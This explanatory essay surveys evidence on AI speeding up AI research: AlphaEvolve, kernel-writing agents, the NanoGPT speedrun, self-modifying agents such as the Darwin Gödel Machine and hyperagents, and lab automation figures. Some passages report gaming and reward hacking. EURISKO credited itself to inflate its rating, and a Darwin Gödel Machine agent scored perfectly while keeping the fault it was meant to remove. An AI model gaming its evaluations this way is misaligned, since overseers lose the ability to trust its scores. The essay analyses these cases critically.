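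A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing TPUs. In two days it had found better rules for deciding what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. This gain is far larger than Gemini's, most likely because Google's engineers had already made Gemini's training so efficient. Google DeepMind selected these successes itself and did not report how many attempts failed. In July 2026 the engineer Laurynas Tamulevičius announced that Google had made the system generally available to its cloud customers.

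People still have to decide what to ask for, and this can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics and found that the experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring until the system produced valid solutions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar process in AI safety research, where a team used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity. The team would build a test environment, try a short run, find that the results were worse on measures the system hadn't been optimising, work out why, and start again with a larger run. AlphaEvolve made writing code much easier, and the researchers spent more of their time specifying and checking the goal.

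AlphaEvolve is also an odd example of a specialised tool, since the same system works on chips, schedules and mathematics. Each application is narrow because of the evaluation function that a person writes for it.

### Programs that write kernels

Many other groups now use language models to write kernels, and some report much larger speed-ups than Google's 23 per cent. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) reports kernels that were, on average, 11.2 times as fast as those from PyTorch's automatic compiler in its own timing tests on 235 problems. These speed-ups depend heavily on what the new kernel replaces.

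*AdaExplore* (2026) compares its kernels with two baselines, PyTorch's standard code and code by human experts. For one common operation, its best kernel was 7.2 times as fast as PyTorch's and 1.75 times as fast as the experts'. For a form of attention, the best kernel was 18 times as fast as PyTorch's but took 6.5 times as long as the experts' version, and only 11 of 50 attempts gave correct results. The comparison with PyTorch alone would make the second kernel look like the greater success. *AdaExplore* found it very hard to improve on existing code for ordinary matrix multiplication, which engineers have been optimising for decades.

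A few extreme results can also inflate an average. KernelPro, the system in *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026), achieved an average speed-up of 4.69× on one set of tasks, partly because a few of the original programs were extremely inefficient. Capping each task's speed-up at 10× lowers the average to 3.25×, and a 5× cap lowers it to 2.61×, which is still a substantial gain.

The scaffold, meaning the procedure around the model, also makes a large difference. *JAXBench* (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro five kernels to write for Google's TPUs. When the model made many independent attempts, it produced a correct version of one of the five, and the average speed-up was 1.07×. When it could revise its attempts and had extra background material, all five were correct and the average speed-up was 3.82×. The model was the same, so nearly all of the difference came from the scaffold.

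These systems often use the same kind of reasoning as a human engineer. *AutoKernel* (2026) uses Amdahl's law to choose which kernel to work on and tests each candidate for correctness in five stages before timing it. It moves to the next kernel once the current one is twice as fast or reaches 90 per cent of the chip's maximum speed.

Hardware limits how fast a program can run, which matters for any argument about feedback. In *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (2026), AI agents wrote three kernels for a new AI chip and made them 9.3 times as fast on average. The original kernels took between 4.6 and 21.3 times the minimum time the hardware allows, which is the main reason some gained much more than others. The finished kernels take only 11 to 25 per cent longer than that minimum. Even a far more intelligent system could therefore make them at most 1.25 times as fast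 as they are now, unless it changed the calculation or the chip.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun improve a whole training recipe, including its kernels. They compete to train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Each record-holder publishes the code, and the next contributor starts from it. The record fell from 45 minutes in mid-2024 to less than three minutes by May 2025.

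The later progress came from many small changes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from a period in 2025, ten to the model and its training and six to the engineering. By its rough estimates, each saved between half a second and four seconds, and together they saved 28 seconds. This looks very much like innovation as Hanson describes it, where a community accumulates small insights that no single member would have found.

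Most of the savings came from needing less calculation, and relatively little came from doing the same calculation faster, according to *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*. These estimates are approximate because Claude and OpenAI's Codex made them from the record-holders' code. If they are right, a tool that only writes faster kernels would miss the larger source of improvement.

In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce this history. They gave an agent the code for one record and asked it to achieve the next, with or without hints describing what the human contributor had changed. If the human had cut the time from ten minutes to eight and the agent reached nine, it had recovered half of the speed-up. Across 19 such steps, agents without hints recovered less than 20 per cent on average. The best result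 with hints was about 46 per cent, which OpenAI's o3-mini achieved when given all three kinds of hint, including pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English).

The agents did worse when they had to build on their own work. The best agent started from the original code and built each later step on its own previous result. It recovered about 60 per cent of the first speed-up, 20 per cent of the second and none of the third. This is close to a direct test of whether improvements accumulate, and the agents failed it. But the models date from early 2025 and are far behind today's, so the result is now mainly useful as a baseline.

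By May 2026 agents were setting records. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the company ran Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 for two weeks on a separate track of the contest. Contestants on this track try to use as few training steps as possible, and may change only the optimiser (the learning algorithm) and related settings. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 in 2,950, up to 2 per cent fewer than the human best of 2,990. The agents carried out about 10,000 runs and used 14,000 hours of GPU time. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent.

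The agents were good at tuning settings and combining methods but poor at inventing new ones. In one phase Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. Both record runs relied on Contra-Muon, a method that a human contributor had recently published. Claude found it only because a restart led it to look at the contest's latest submissions. People overtook the agents between two phases, and the agents then used the new human methods to retake the lead.

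Some of the agents' failures came from poor judgement. They would test a new optimiser without first adjusting basic settings to suit it, and then abandon it. GPT-5.5 stopped some runs before the planned reduction in the learning rate had finished, so it may have rejected methods that would have done well. Agents kept adding components and rarely checked whether the old ones still helped. When Prime Intellect had Claude remove parts of its final recipe and adjust the rest, the recipe needed about 20 fewer steps. The company considers the result a lower bound on what agents can do, and since this was a single informal trial, a more careful setup could well do better.

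Agents have also started to improve the record in the main contest. Yiping Wang (2026) reported in a social media post in June that a system from a group called Recursive_SI had cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34. This was a 3 per cent improvement to a recipe that people had already made about 34 times as fast.

### Which gains fed back?

A tool contributes to accelerating progress only if it helps produce better tools. Automatic differentiation did this on a large scale, since nearly every later system in AI research, including the language models that now write kernels, depends on gradients that software calculates. But better language models have not made gradients much easier to obtain, because that step was already almost effortless. Automatic differentiation therefore raised productivity permanently and supported later feedback loops, but did not itself become a loop that strengthened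 with each cycle.

AlphaEvolve completes a loop more literally. Novikov and colleagues report that it cut the training time of Gemini, the language model it runs on, by 1 per cent. They also report that it works better with stronger models, whereas FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system of this kind, didn't benefit from larger ones. A better Gemini should therefore make a better AlphaEvolve. But the effect is small. If the saving went entirely into more training, Gemini would get 1 per cent more of it, which would hardly change its ability to write code. AlphaEvolve also can't repeat the gain on the same kernel indefinitely, so it would need new targets to keep the loop going, and people still choose those and write the tests.

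Most of the kernel results are one-off savings in this sense. Every later run needs less compute, which can free up compute for more experiments, but the next round of optimisation starts closer to the limits of the chip. There will be more to optimise as long as people keep introducing new chips and model architectures, which reset those limits.

The best example of a gain that spread is Muon, an optimiser that human contributors invented for the speedrun, a small contest. Other researchers later showed that it helps train much larger language models. AI agents in the 2026 trial then spent most of their effort on variations of Muon, which refined it. Every step depended on published code. This is how Drexler describes recursive improvement, although people made the crucial invention and AI has so far played the smaller part.

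Drexler considers the most important effect to be that people attempt more when each step takes less time and effort. This effect also has the least evidence. A speed-up on a fixed task is easy to measure, but nobody has reported how many additional kernels Google's engineers optimised after the work went from weeks to days, or how many new architectures became practical as a result. If they produced the same kernels sooner, the tool reduced labour costs. If they optimised hundreds of kernels that had never been worth an expert's time, the 1 per cent saving from a single kernel would greatly understate the tool's effect on research.

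## What happens when an agent rewrites its own code?

AlphaEvolve rewrites whatever program a person gives it, but its own procedure stays as its engineers wrote it. An agent that edits its own scaffold comes closer to Yudkowsky's seed AI, because each change can affect how well the agent makes the next one.

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO was an early self-modifying program. It ran on heuristics, rules of thumb such as "look at extreme cases", and stored them in the same form as its other data, so it could use heuristics to revise heuristics. In 1981 it designed a fleet that won a national war-game tournament, although Lenat steered the search and threw out many bad ideas. After that, its new heuristics became less and less useful. Lenat decided that the program lacked everyday knowledge and spent the following decades trying to supply it. He also found that one heuristic had earned one of the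 system's highest ratings just by adding its name to the credits for other heuristics' discoveries.

### From proof to testing

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite would increase its expected success. The program contains a description of its own code and its goal, and it searches for proofs about them. It can rewrite any part of itself this way, including the part that searches for proofs.

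Such proofs are out of reach for realistic AI systems. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a coding agent that gets a new tool for running tests. Even this seemingly obvious improvement may not help, because its effect depends on how the underlying language model was trained, and a tool that suits one agent may confuse another. Nobody could prove beforehand whether the tool would help, but it is easy to add it and see what happens. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no version of Schmidhuber's idea was feasible until there were capable language-model agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each change instead of requiring a proof.

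### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The DGM starts with one deliberately simple coding agent, which consists of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing or overwriting files. In the main experiment, it then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed, and proposes one general improvement.
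3. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes this change to a copy of its own scaffold.
4. The resulting child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best children go on to another 140.
5. The child enters the archive with its score, provided that it runs and can still edit code.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. The chance is proportional to a weight:

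weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) ÷ (1 + number of working children)

An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, while one with the same score and four children gets 0.1. A childless agent that solves only 20 per cent of the tasks gets about 0.05. The system therefore favours high-scoring agents with few children, but it never rules out weak ones.

A child agent can enter the archive even if it performs worse than its parent. This was useful because the line that led to the best agent got worse twice, at rounds 4 and 56, before it improved again.

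### What 80 rounds achieved

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. In this benchmark, an agent tries to fix problems in open-source Python projects, and tests then check its fixes. On Polyglot, a set of smaller exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14 to 38 per cent.

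The changes were sensible and fairly modest. The first agent could edit a file only by rewriting the whole file, while later ones could view chosen lines and replace specific text. Later agents also made several attempts at a task and had a language model pick the best.

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three variants:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
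| The first agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| The system always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive, so it always edits the latest agent | 23% | 14% |

When the first agent made every change, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 in the full system. Nearly two-thirds of the gain did not require agents to get better at editing themselves, and self-modification can explain the other 11 points. Another sign that self-modification helped is that 51 per cent of the child agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the first agent did all the editing. The archive made an even larger difference, because without it one bad change held back every later agent.

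The compared versions ran for the same number of rounds, but their costs differed. A full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000 each. More money might not have helped the version in which the first agent did the editing, since its progress slowed early, but the experiment doesn't settle this.

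These figures show that the self-modifying system finished with a higher score, but not that later rounds improved faster than earlier ones. A percentage score is a poor way to detect acceleration because it can't pass 100 and the easiest tasks are usually solved first.

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and concluded that it was no longer a good measure of coding ability. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and at least 59 per cent of the 138 difficult problems in the audit had tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. These flaws affect the 50 per cent score more than the comparison between the first and last agents, because both agents used the same language model and faced the same faulty tests. But a better scaffold may make it easier for a model to use what it remembers from training.

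The headline result may overstate the improvement, because the system selected agents on the same SWE-bench tasks that produced it, and o1 was given the official tests when it proposed changes. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes by hand and found no copied answers. Polyglot provides a better check, because they also ran the best agent on the full benchmark, and most of those tasks had not been used in the search. The score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, a gain about a third smaller than on the tasks used in the search.

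### Did the gains belong to the scaffold?

The language models stayed frozen throughout. Zhang and colleagues would like such a system to train its own model eventually, but left that for later because of cost and complexity. To test whether the gains depended on a particular model, they tried other models in both the first scaffold and the best scaffold from each run.

| Benchmark | Model | First scaffold | Best scaffold |
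|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues interpret both sets of results as evidence that the improvements generalise. That is convincing for SWE-bench, where a newer model benefited even more than the original one, but not for Polyglot. The agents in the Polyglot run solved their tasks with o3-mini, and the score reached 30.7 per cent after 80 rounds of self-modification. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32 per cent in the first scaffold, without any self-modification. The evolved scaffold probably did little more than make up for weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

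Scaffolds transferred between benchmarks with mixed success. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent improved only from 20 to 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench.

The Polyglot run also makes it hard to say what "self" was improving. The design assumes that an agent with a better coding score will be better at editing itself, since both involve coding. But the run used o3-mini for the scored tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the editing, and o1 to choose what to edit. The three models shared a scaffold but came from two companies, and Drexler could fairly describe the system as a small collection of services.

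### Changing how the system improves itself

Chen and colleagues class the DGM with systems that change their behaviour in use, rather than their weights, their evaluator or the research process. Its changes to the scaffold persist, whereas corrections to a draft don't carry over to later tasks. But people wrote the instructions for diagnosing failures and the rule for choosing which agents would produce new versions, and the agents couldn't change either.

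*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other designs from late 2025. Live-SWE-agent rewrites its tools while working on a problem instead of between rounds. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by how well their whole line of descendants performs. Under such a rule, an agent that solves 40 per cent of the tasks and has descendants that reach 55 per cent would be a better parent than one that solves 45 per cent and has descendants that never pass 46. This comes closer to measuring the ability to produce better successors, which is what matters in the single-system picture.

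Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) went further in *Hyperagents* and let the system edit its own improvement procedure. They point out that a higher score in the DGM means better self-editing only when the task is coding. An agent that gets better at writing poetry, for example, doesn't get better at changing its code. Their "hyperagent" is a single program containing a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that can rewrite both the task agent and itself.

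On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the DGM had. In another test, they predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and the median score rose from 0 to 71 per cent. That rise overstates the improvement, since the first agent scored zero only because it didn't answer in the required format, and tossing a coin would get about half the papers right. After people rewrote the DGM's instructions to suit this task, it reached 59 per cent, which was not statistically significantly different from the hyperagents' score. The clearest advantage of hyperagents was that they didn't need people to rewrite their instructions for the task.

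A third task was to write reward functions, the scoring rules by which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. The hyperagents practised writing rewards for walking, and Zhang and colleagues then asked for one that would raise the robot's body as high as possible. The hyperagents nearly always wrote a reward that made the robot jump, while the DGM with rewritten instructions often wrote one that only made it stand up tall.

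The best evidence that a system can get better at improving agents comes from moving meta agents to a new task. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, stopped them from changing further, and gave them 50 rounds to improve an agent that grades solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The median score rose from 0 to 63 per cent, whereas the original meta agent made no progress in the median run. Moving only the evolved meta agent gave 62 per cent and moving only the evolved task agent gave 10 per cent, so mostly skill at improving agents carried over.

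The meta agents showed this skill in the records they had started to keep, which included every generation's score and notes on what had gone wrong. According to one note, an attempt to make the paper reviewer less harsh had gone too far, and the reviewer was now accepting 94 per cent of papers.

The advantage nearly disappeared, however, when the system had more time. Zhang and colleagues also ran the full system on mathematics grading for 200 rounds, with self-modification switched on. It reached 64 per cent when it started with evolved hyperagents and 61 per cent when it started from scratch, a difference that could easily be chance. The earlier experience gave the system a faster start but not a clearly better result, and they accept that they have not established self-accelerating improvement. The language model, tasks and evaluator stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents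 in the main experiments.

### Changing the weights

SIA, a 2026 system, changes its model as well as its scaffold. The blog post *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes how one agent reads the full record of an attempt and decides whether to rewrite the scaffold or train the weights. On a task of classifying Chinese legal texts, the score stopped improving at 50 per cent with scaffold changes alone, and training the weights as well raised it to 70 per cent. According to the post, the scaffold affects how the agent searches, while the weights affect what the model knows.

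Of these systems, SIA comes closest to being able to change its own underlying model. But its developers measured it on the tasks it was optimising for, without a separate test, so some of the gain may not extend to other tasks. A model that gets better at classifying legal texts also doesn't necessarily get better at deciding how to retrain itself, so the loop could include the weights and still not be recursive in Yudkowsky's sense.

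In Karpathy's autoresearch program, an agent edits the training script for a different, tiny language model, trains that model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if one measure of quality improves. The agent kept about 20 of some 700 edits. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11 per cent, and they still worked on a model with twice as many layers. The agent itself stayed the same, so in Chen and colleagues' terms this is automated research, where gains build up across systems instead of within one.

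Agents do less well when they have to manage a larger project. The same blog post describes PostTrainBench, in which agents run the later stages of a language model's training by themselves. The best run achieved 23 per cent of the human baseline on average, although agents beat human experts on the one subtask with an unambiguous score. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, where agents had a day to build another agent, 5 of 39 configurations beat a simple baseline that a human engineer had made. The same prompt could produce a working agent one time and a broken one the next.

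### Who supplies the score?

| System | What changes | What stays fixed | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scaffold | Language models, diagnosis instructions, choice of parents | Coding benchmarks |
| Hyperagents | Scaffold and improvement procedure | Language model, tasks, choice of parents in the main runs | Coding tests, human decisions and grades, a robot simulator |
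| SIA | Scaffold and weights | The automatic checker | The automatic checker |
| autoresearch | A training script, and so the weights of a small model | The editing agent and the time limit | One measure of the small model's quality |

People chose the score in all four cases. Chen and colleagues find that self-improvement works best where the check is most reliable. They rank formal proof checkers highest and a model's opinion of its own work lowest.

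A few systems now change the evaluator too. Chen and colleagues mention the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which develops agents and their evaluators together, and Escher-Loop, in which agents improve themselves and other agents against a benchmark that keeps changing. Changing the evaluator is reasonable because a fixed test stops being informative once the agents have mastered it. But if a system can alter the test, a higher score may only mean that the test has become easier. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a more open-ended process is harder to keep from degenerating.

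Scores can mislead even when the system can't change the evaluator. In a side experiment meant to remove a particular fault from the DGM's agents, one agent achieved a perfect score while still having the fault. Researchers found comparable behaviour in the Meta-Agent Challenge and PostTrainBench, and according to the blog post, it becomes more frequent and harder to spot as models get stronger. The problem is worse in a self-improving system than in a one-off test, because high-scoring agents become parents and their descendants can inherit the behaviour. Developers can catch some cases by reading the records and testing on tasks the system has never seen, but both take human work that the loop was supposed to save.

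### Self-improvement or tuning?

Two findings lend some support to the single-system picture. The DGM did better when agents edited themselves than when the first agent did all the editing, and hyperagents carried their skill at improving agents to a new task. But both experiments were small. The DGM ran on a language model from 2024 and cost very little by a large laboratory's standards. Its creators froze the model's weights to save money, so the experiment did not test how far a system could get by changing them.

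The other reading is that people are tuning a tool and have automated some of the tuning. They pick the language model, the tasks and the score, and the run ends when the budget runs out. The improvements also support this reading. One of the DGM's main discoveries was a better way to edit text, but human engineers had already developed this kind of editor, and hyperagents had one from the start. Engelbart was also enthusiastic about better text editing. Yudkowsky objected that such tools leave the thinking unchanged, and his objection applies equally to a new scaffold around a frozen model.

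Better models may also make some of this work unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in the DGM paper that newer models need less scaffolding on current coding benchmarks, though they expect harder tasks to still need it. Chen and colleagues think that much of the gain from self-evolving agents currently comes from better engineering, not recursion. They cite a benchmark of "skills", written procedures that an agent can load when needed. Skills written by people raised the success rate by 16.2 points, while skills written by language models made no measurable difference.

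Good scaffolds also transfer easily between models. A system called LIFE-HARNESS improved a scaffold using a small model with 4 billion weights, and the same changes helped seventeen other models, according to the blog post. Once published, a scaffold that an agent has rewritten behaves like one of Drexler's tools. Sharing may also help the agents themselves. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment called SAGE, which gave the same computing power to isolated agents and to agents that could watch their peers, and measured when shared experience led to improvements that isolated agents couldn't make.

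For now, the second reading fits the evidence better, mainly because none of these experiments shows later rounds improving faster than earlier ones. But "tuning" understates the hyperagents result, in which the system improved its method of tuning and the better method worked on an unfamiliar task. To support the single-system picture convincingly, a model would have to get better at choosing its own next changes, including changes to its weights. Each further gain would also have to take less effort than the last, on tasks not used in training.

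## How much do AI agents speed up the laboratories that build them?

Self-rewriting agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine ran for a few weeks on frozen models and small budgets. A frontier laboratory can also change its models' weights. It has far more chips, runs thousands of agents at once and uses each new model to help build the next. If AI is speeding up its own development anywhere, it is probably doing so in these laboratories.

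The laboratories' figures measure five things: the share of code that AI writes, the output of each employee, the speed at which AI completes a fixed experiment, the quality of its research judgement, and the pace of AI progress as a whole. One can rise a lot while another rises only a little. For example, a team might have AI write all its code and finish four times as much per researcher, but if every experiment still waits a week for available chips, the next model may arrive no sooner.

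### Who writes the code

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code its staff merged into the company's shared codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code, the company's coding agent, launched in February 2025. Anthropic considers the 80 per cent figure conservative because its method misses some of the lines Claude wrote, and the lines not credited to Claude include files generated by ordinary software. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, a figure that also counts scripts and experimental code.

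The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which suggests that 80 per cent really is too low. If people still wrote the other 20 per cent, they would be writing 1.6 times as much code by hand as in 2024, even though they now spend much of their time directing Claude and reviewing its work. If the figure were 90 per cent, they would be writing a fifth less by hand than in 2024, which is easier to believe.

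Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the figure to estimate the gain in researchers' output. Assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, he found a more than twofold gain in every economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

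Estimates of the gain in research output depend on the assumptions behind them. If research output has an elasticity of one third with respect to code, eight times the code gives twice the output, since the cube root of 8 is 2. If half of the new lines are padding, the real increase in code is fourfold and output rises by about 60 per cent. With an elasticity of one fifth and no padding, output rises by about 50 per cent.

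### Do people know how much faster they are?

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI model. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many people may not have thought hard about the question.

The question covered only the kinds of projects that staff would have worked on anyway, so it left out work that people attempt because Claude has made it easy. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of software error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. This is the effect Drexler expects from lower friction, and one of the few concrete cases anyone has published. But Anthropic would not have spent four years of an engineer's time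 on these errors, so the fixes were presumably worth less than that to the company and shouldn't count as four years of extra research.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It also cited its own research on how badly people estimate their gains from AI.

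That research included a randomised trial in 2025, in which sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20 per cent, but it had slowed them down by 19 per cent, a result that *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also reports. Saving 20 per cent of their time would have meant working 1.25 times as fast. They actually worked about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated theirs by the same factor, their fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold.

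The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) includes newer data from a second experiment. METR thought that AI had probably begun to speed developers up, but it didn't trust the size of the estimate. A fair trial was hard to run because many developers found the tools so useful that they no longer wanted to work without them, and they held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

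### From fixed experiments to open questions

Anthropic's test of making training code run faster gives a cleaner comparison between models. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast eleven months later. The rise is good evidence that models have become much better at reaching a goal someone else has set, but poor evidence of how much they would speed up real training runs, which start from code that engineers have already optimised. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel shortened Gemini's training by only 1 per cent.

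Anthropic also gave agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score is the share of the gap a method closes between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If these were 60 and 80 per cent, a method that reached 70 per cent would close half of the gap. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

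The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another, which is much more than writing code on request. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The agents also worked roughly ten times as many hours as two people working a normal week. They were very good at raising a score that a program could calculate, and AlphaEvolve and the self-rewriting agents succeeded at the same kind of task.

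To test judgement more directly, Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions from January to March 2026 when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the researcher's or the model's idea was better. It chose the model's idea 51 per cent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64 per cent of the time for Mythos Preview.

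The test favours the models, because Anthropic selected moments at which the person had done badly. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If Claude's suggestions win 64 per cent of the time against weak decisions and 20 per cent against strong ones, they would beat a researcher's own choices in most cases only if more than two-thirds of her decisions were weak, which is true of few good researchers. The result suggests that Claude is useful to a researcher who suspects she is stuck, but is not yet able to run the project for her.

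One objection to Anthropic's figures is that the judgement people still supply matters most. Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through brilliant ideas, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude now does well. The NanoGPT speedrun partly supports this, since most of its later gains were small. But agents in that contest took the lead by building on a method that a person had invented, so a few human ideas may matter a great deal even when agents do nearly all the work.

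### "Leads" and "research intern"

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced milestones in automating their own research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

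By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, so nearly two-thirds was still at AL3, the level of close direction. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured, as The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* also reports. Anthropic's definition of "lead" is narrower than the ordinary one, because a person still decides what the project is for.

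Anthropic compiled the index from its own internal records, such as Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude takes on thousands of minor jobs that nobody did before, its share of the work rises even if the rest of the research goes no faster.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work, up from less than one day before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest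 tenth used more than $7,000.

The figure of 3.1 agent-days measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many people the agents could replace, so eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly warns against reading it as three extra researchers for each human one. An agent may spend its eight hours on a dead end, or on something a person would have done in one hour. The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but researchers choose the tasks and may have learned which ones agents can handle. In over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, a person had to step in at least once. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

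OpenAI offers one piece of evidence that is harder to inflate. Traffic has fallen on a once-busy internal channel where researchers sought help with the company's research software. Nobody was trying to improve that figure, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the questions. One team has stopped holding its help sessions and now spends the time improving the system.

*RSI Is the New AGI* reports that the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick found "some marketing" and "a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's June essay. Both September announcements could contain the same mix. Both companies gain from appearing to be ahead, but they also published facts that weaken their case, such as the 20 per cent result and the rate of human intervention.

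### Code review and other queues

Faster coding has made other steps the bottleneck. Anthropic reports that human code review started to hold up its work once engineers were merging much more code. Suppose a change used to take four days to write and one day to review. If writing becomes eight times as fast, the change takes a day and a half, and review grows from a fifth of the total time to two-thirds. The whole job gets only 3.3 times as fast, and making Claude write even faster could save at most another half day.

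Anthropic has responded by having Claude also review proposed code changes before they can merge. The company tested this automated reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, bugs that skilled engineers had missed. Having the same model write and review code speeds up development, but the review loses some of the independence that makes it useful.

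Anthropic's staff now come up with far more projects and tools than the company can pursue, so somebody has to choose among them. Computing power also seems to be scarce at OpenAI. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and within a week the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models of that class fell by 59 per cent. Researchers made up about 85 per cent of the drop by moving work to other models, so they evidently had experiments waiting for chips. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August than in any month since it began counting in January 2025, but its stock of chips had also grown, so agents can't account for all of the increase.

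### Has progress doubled?

None of these measures shows whether AI models are improving faster. Anthropic has set a threshold for that, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough for the company to make two years of progress in one. Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development by the time it reaches that threshold.

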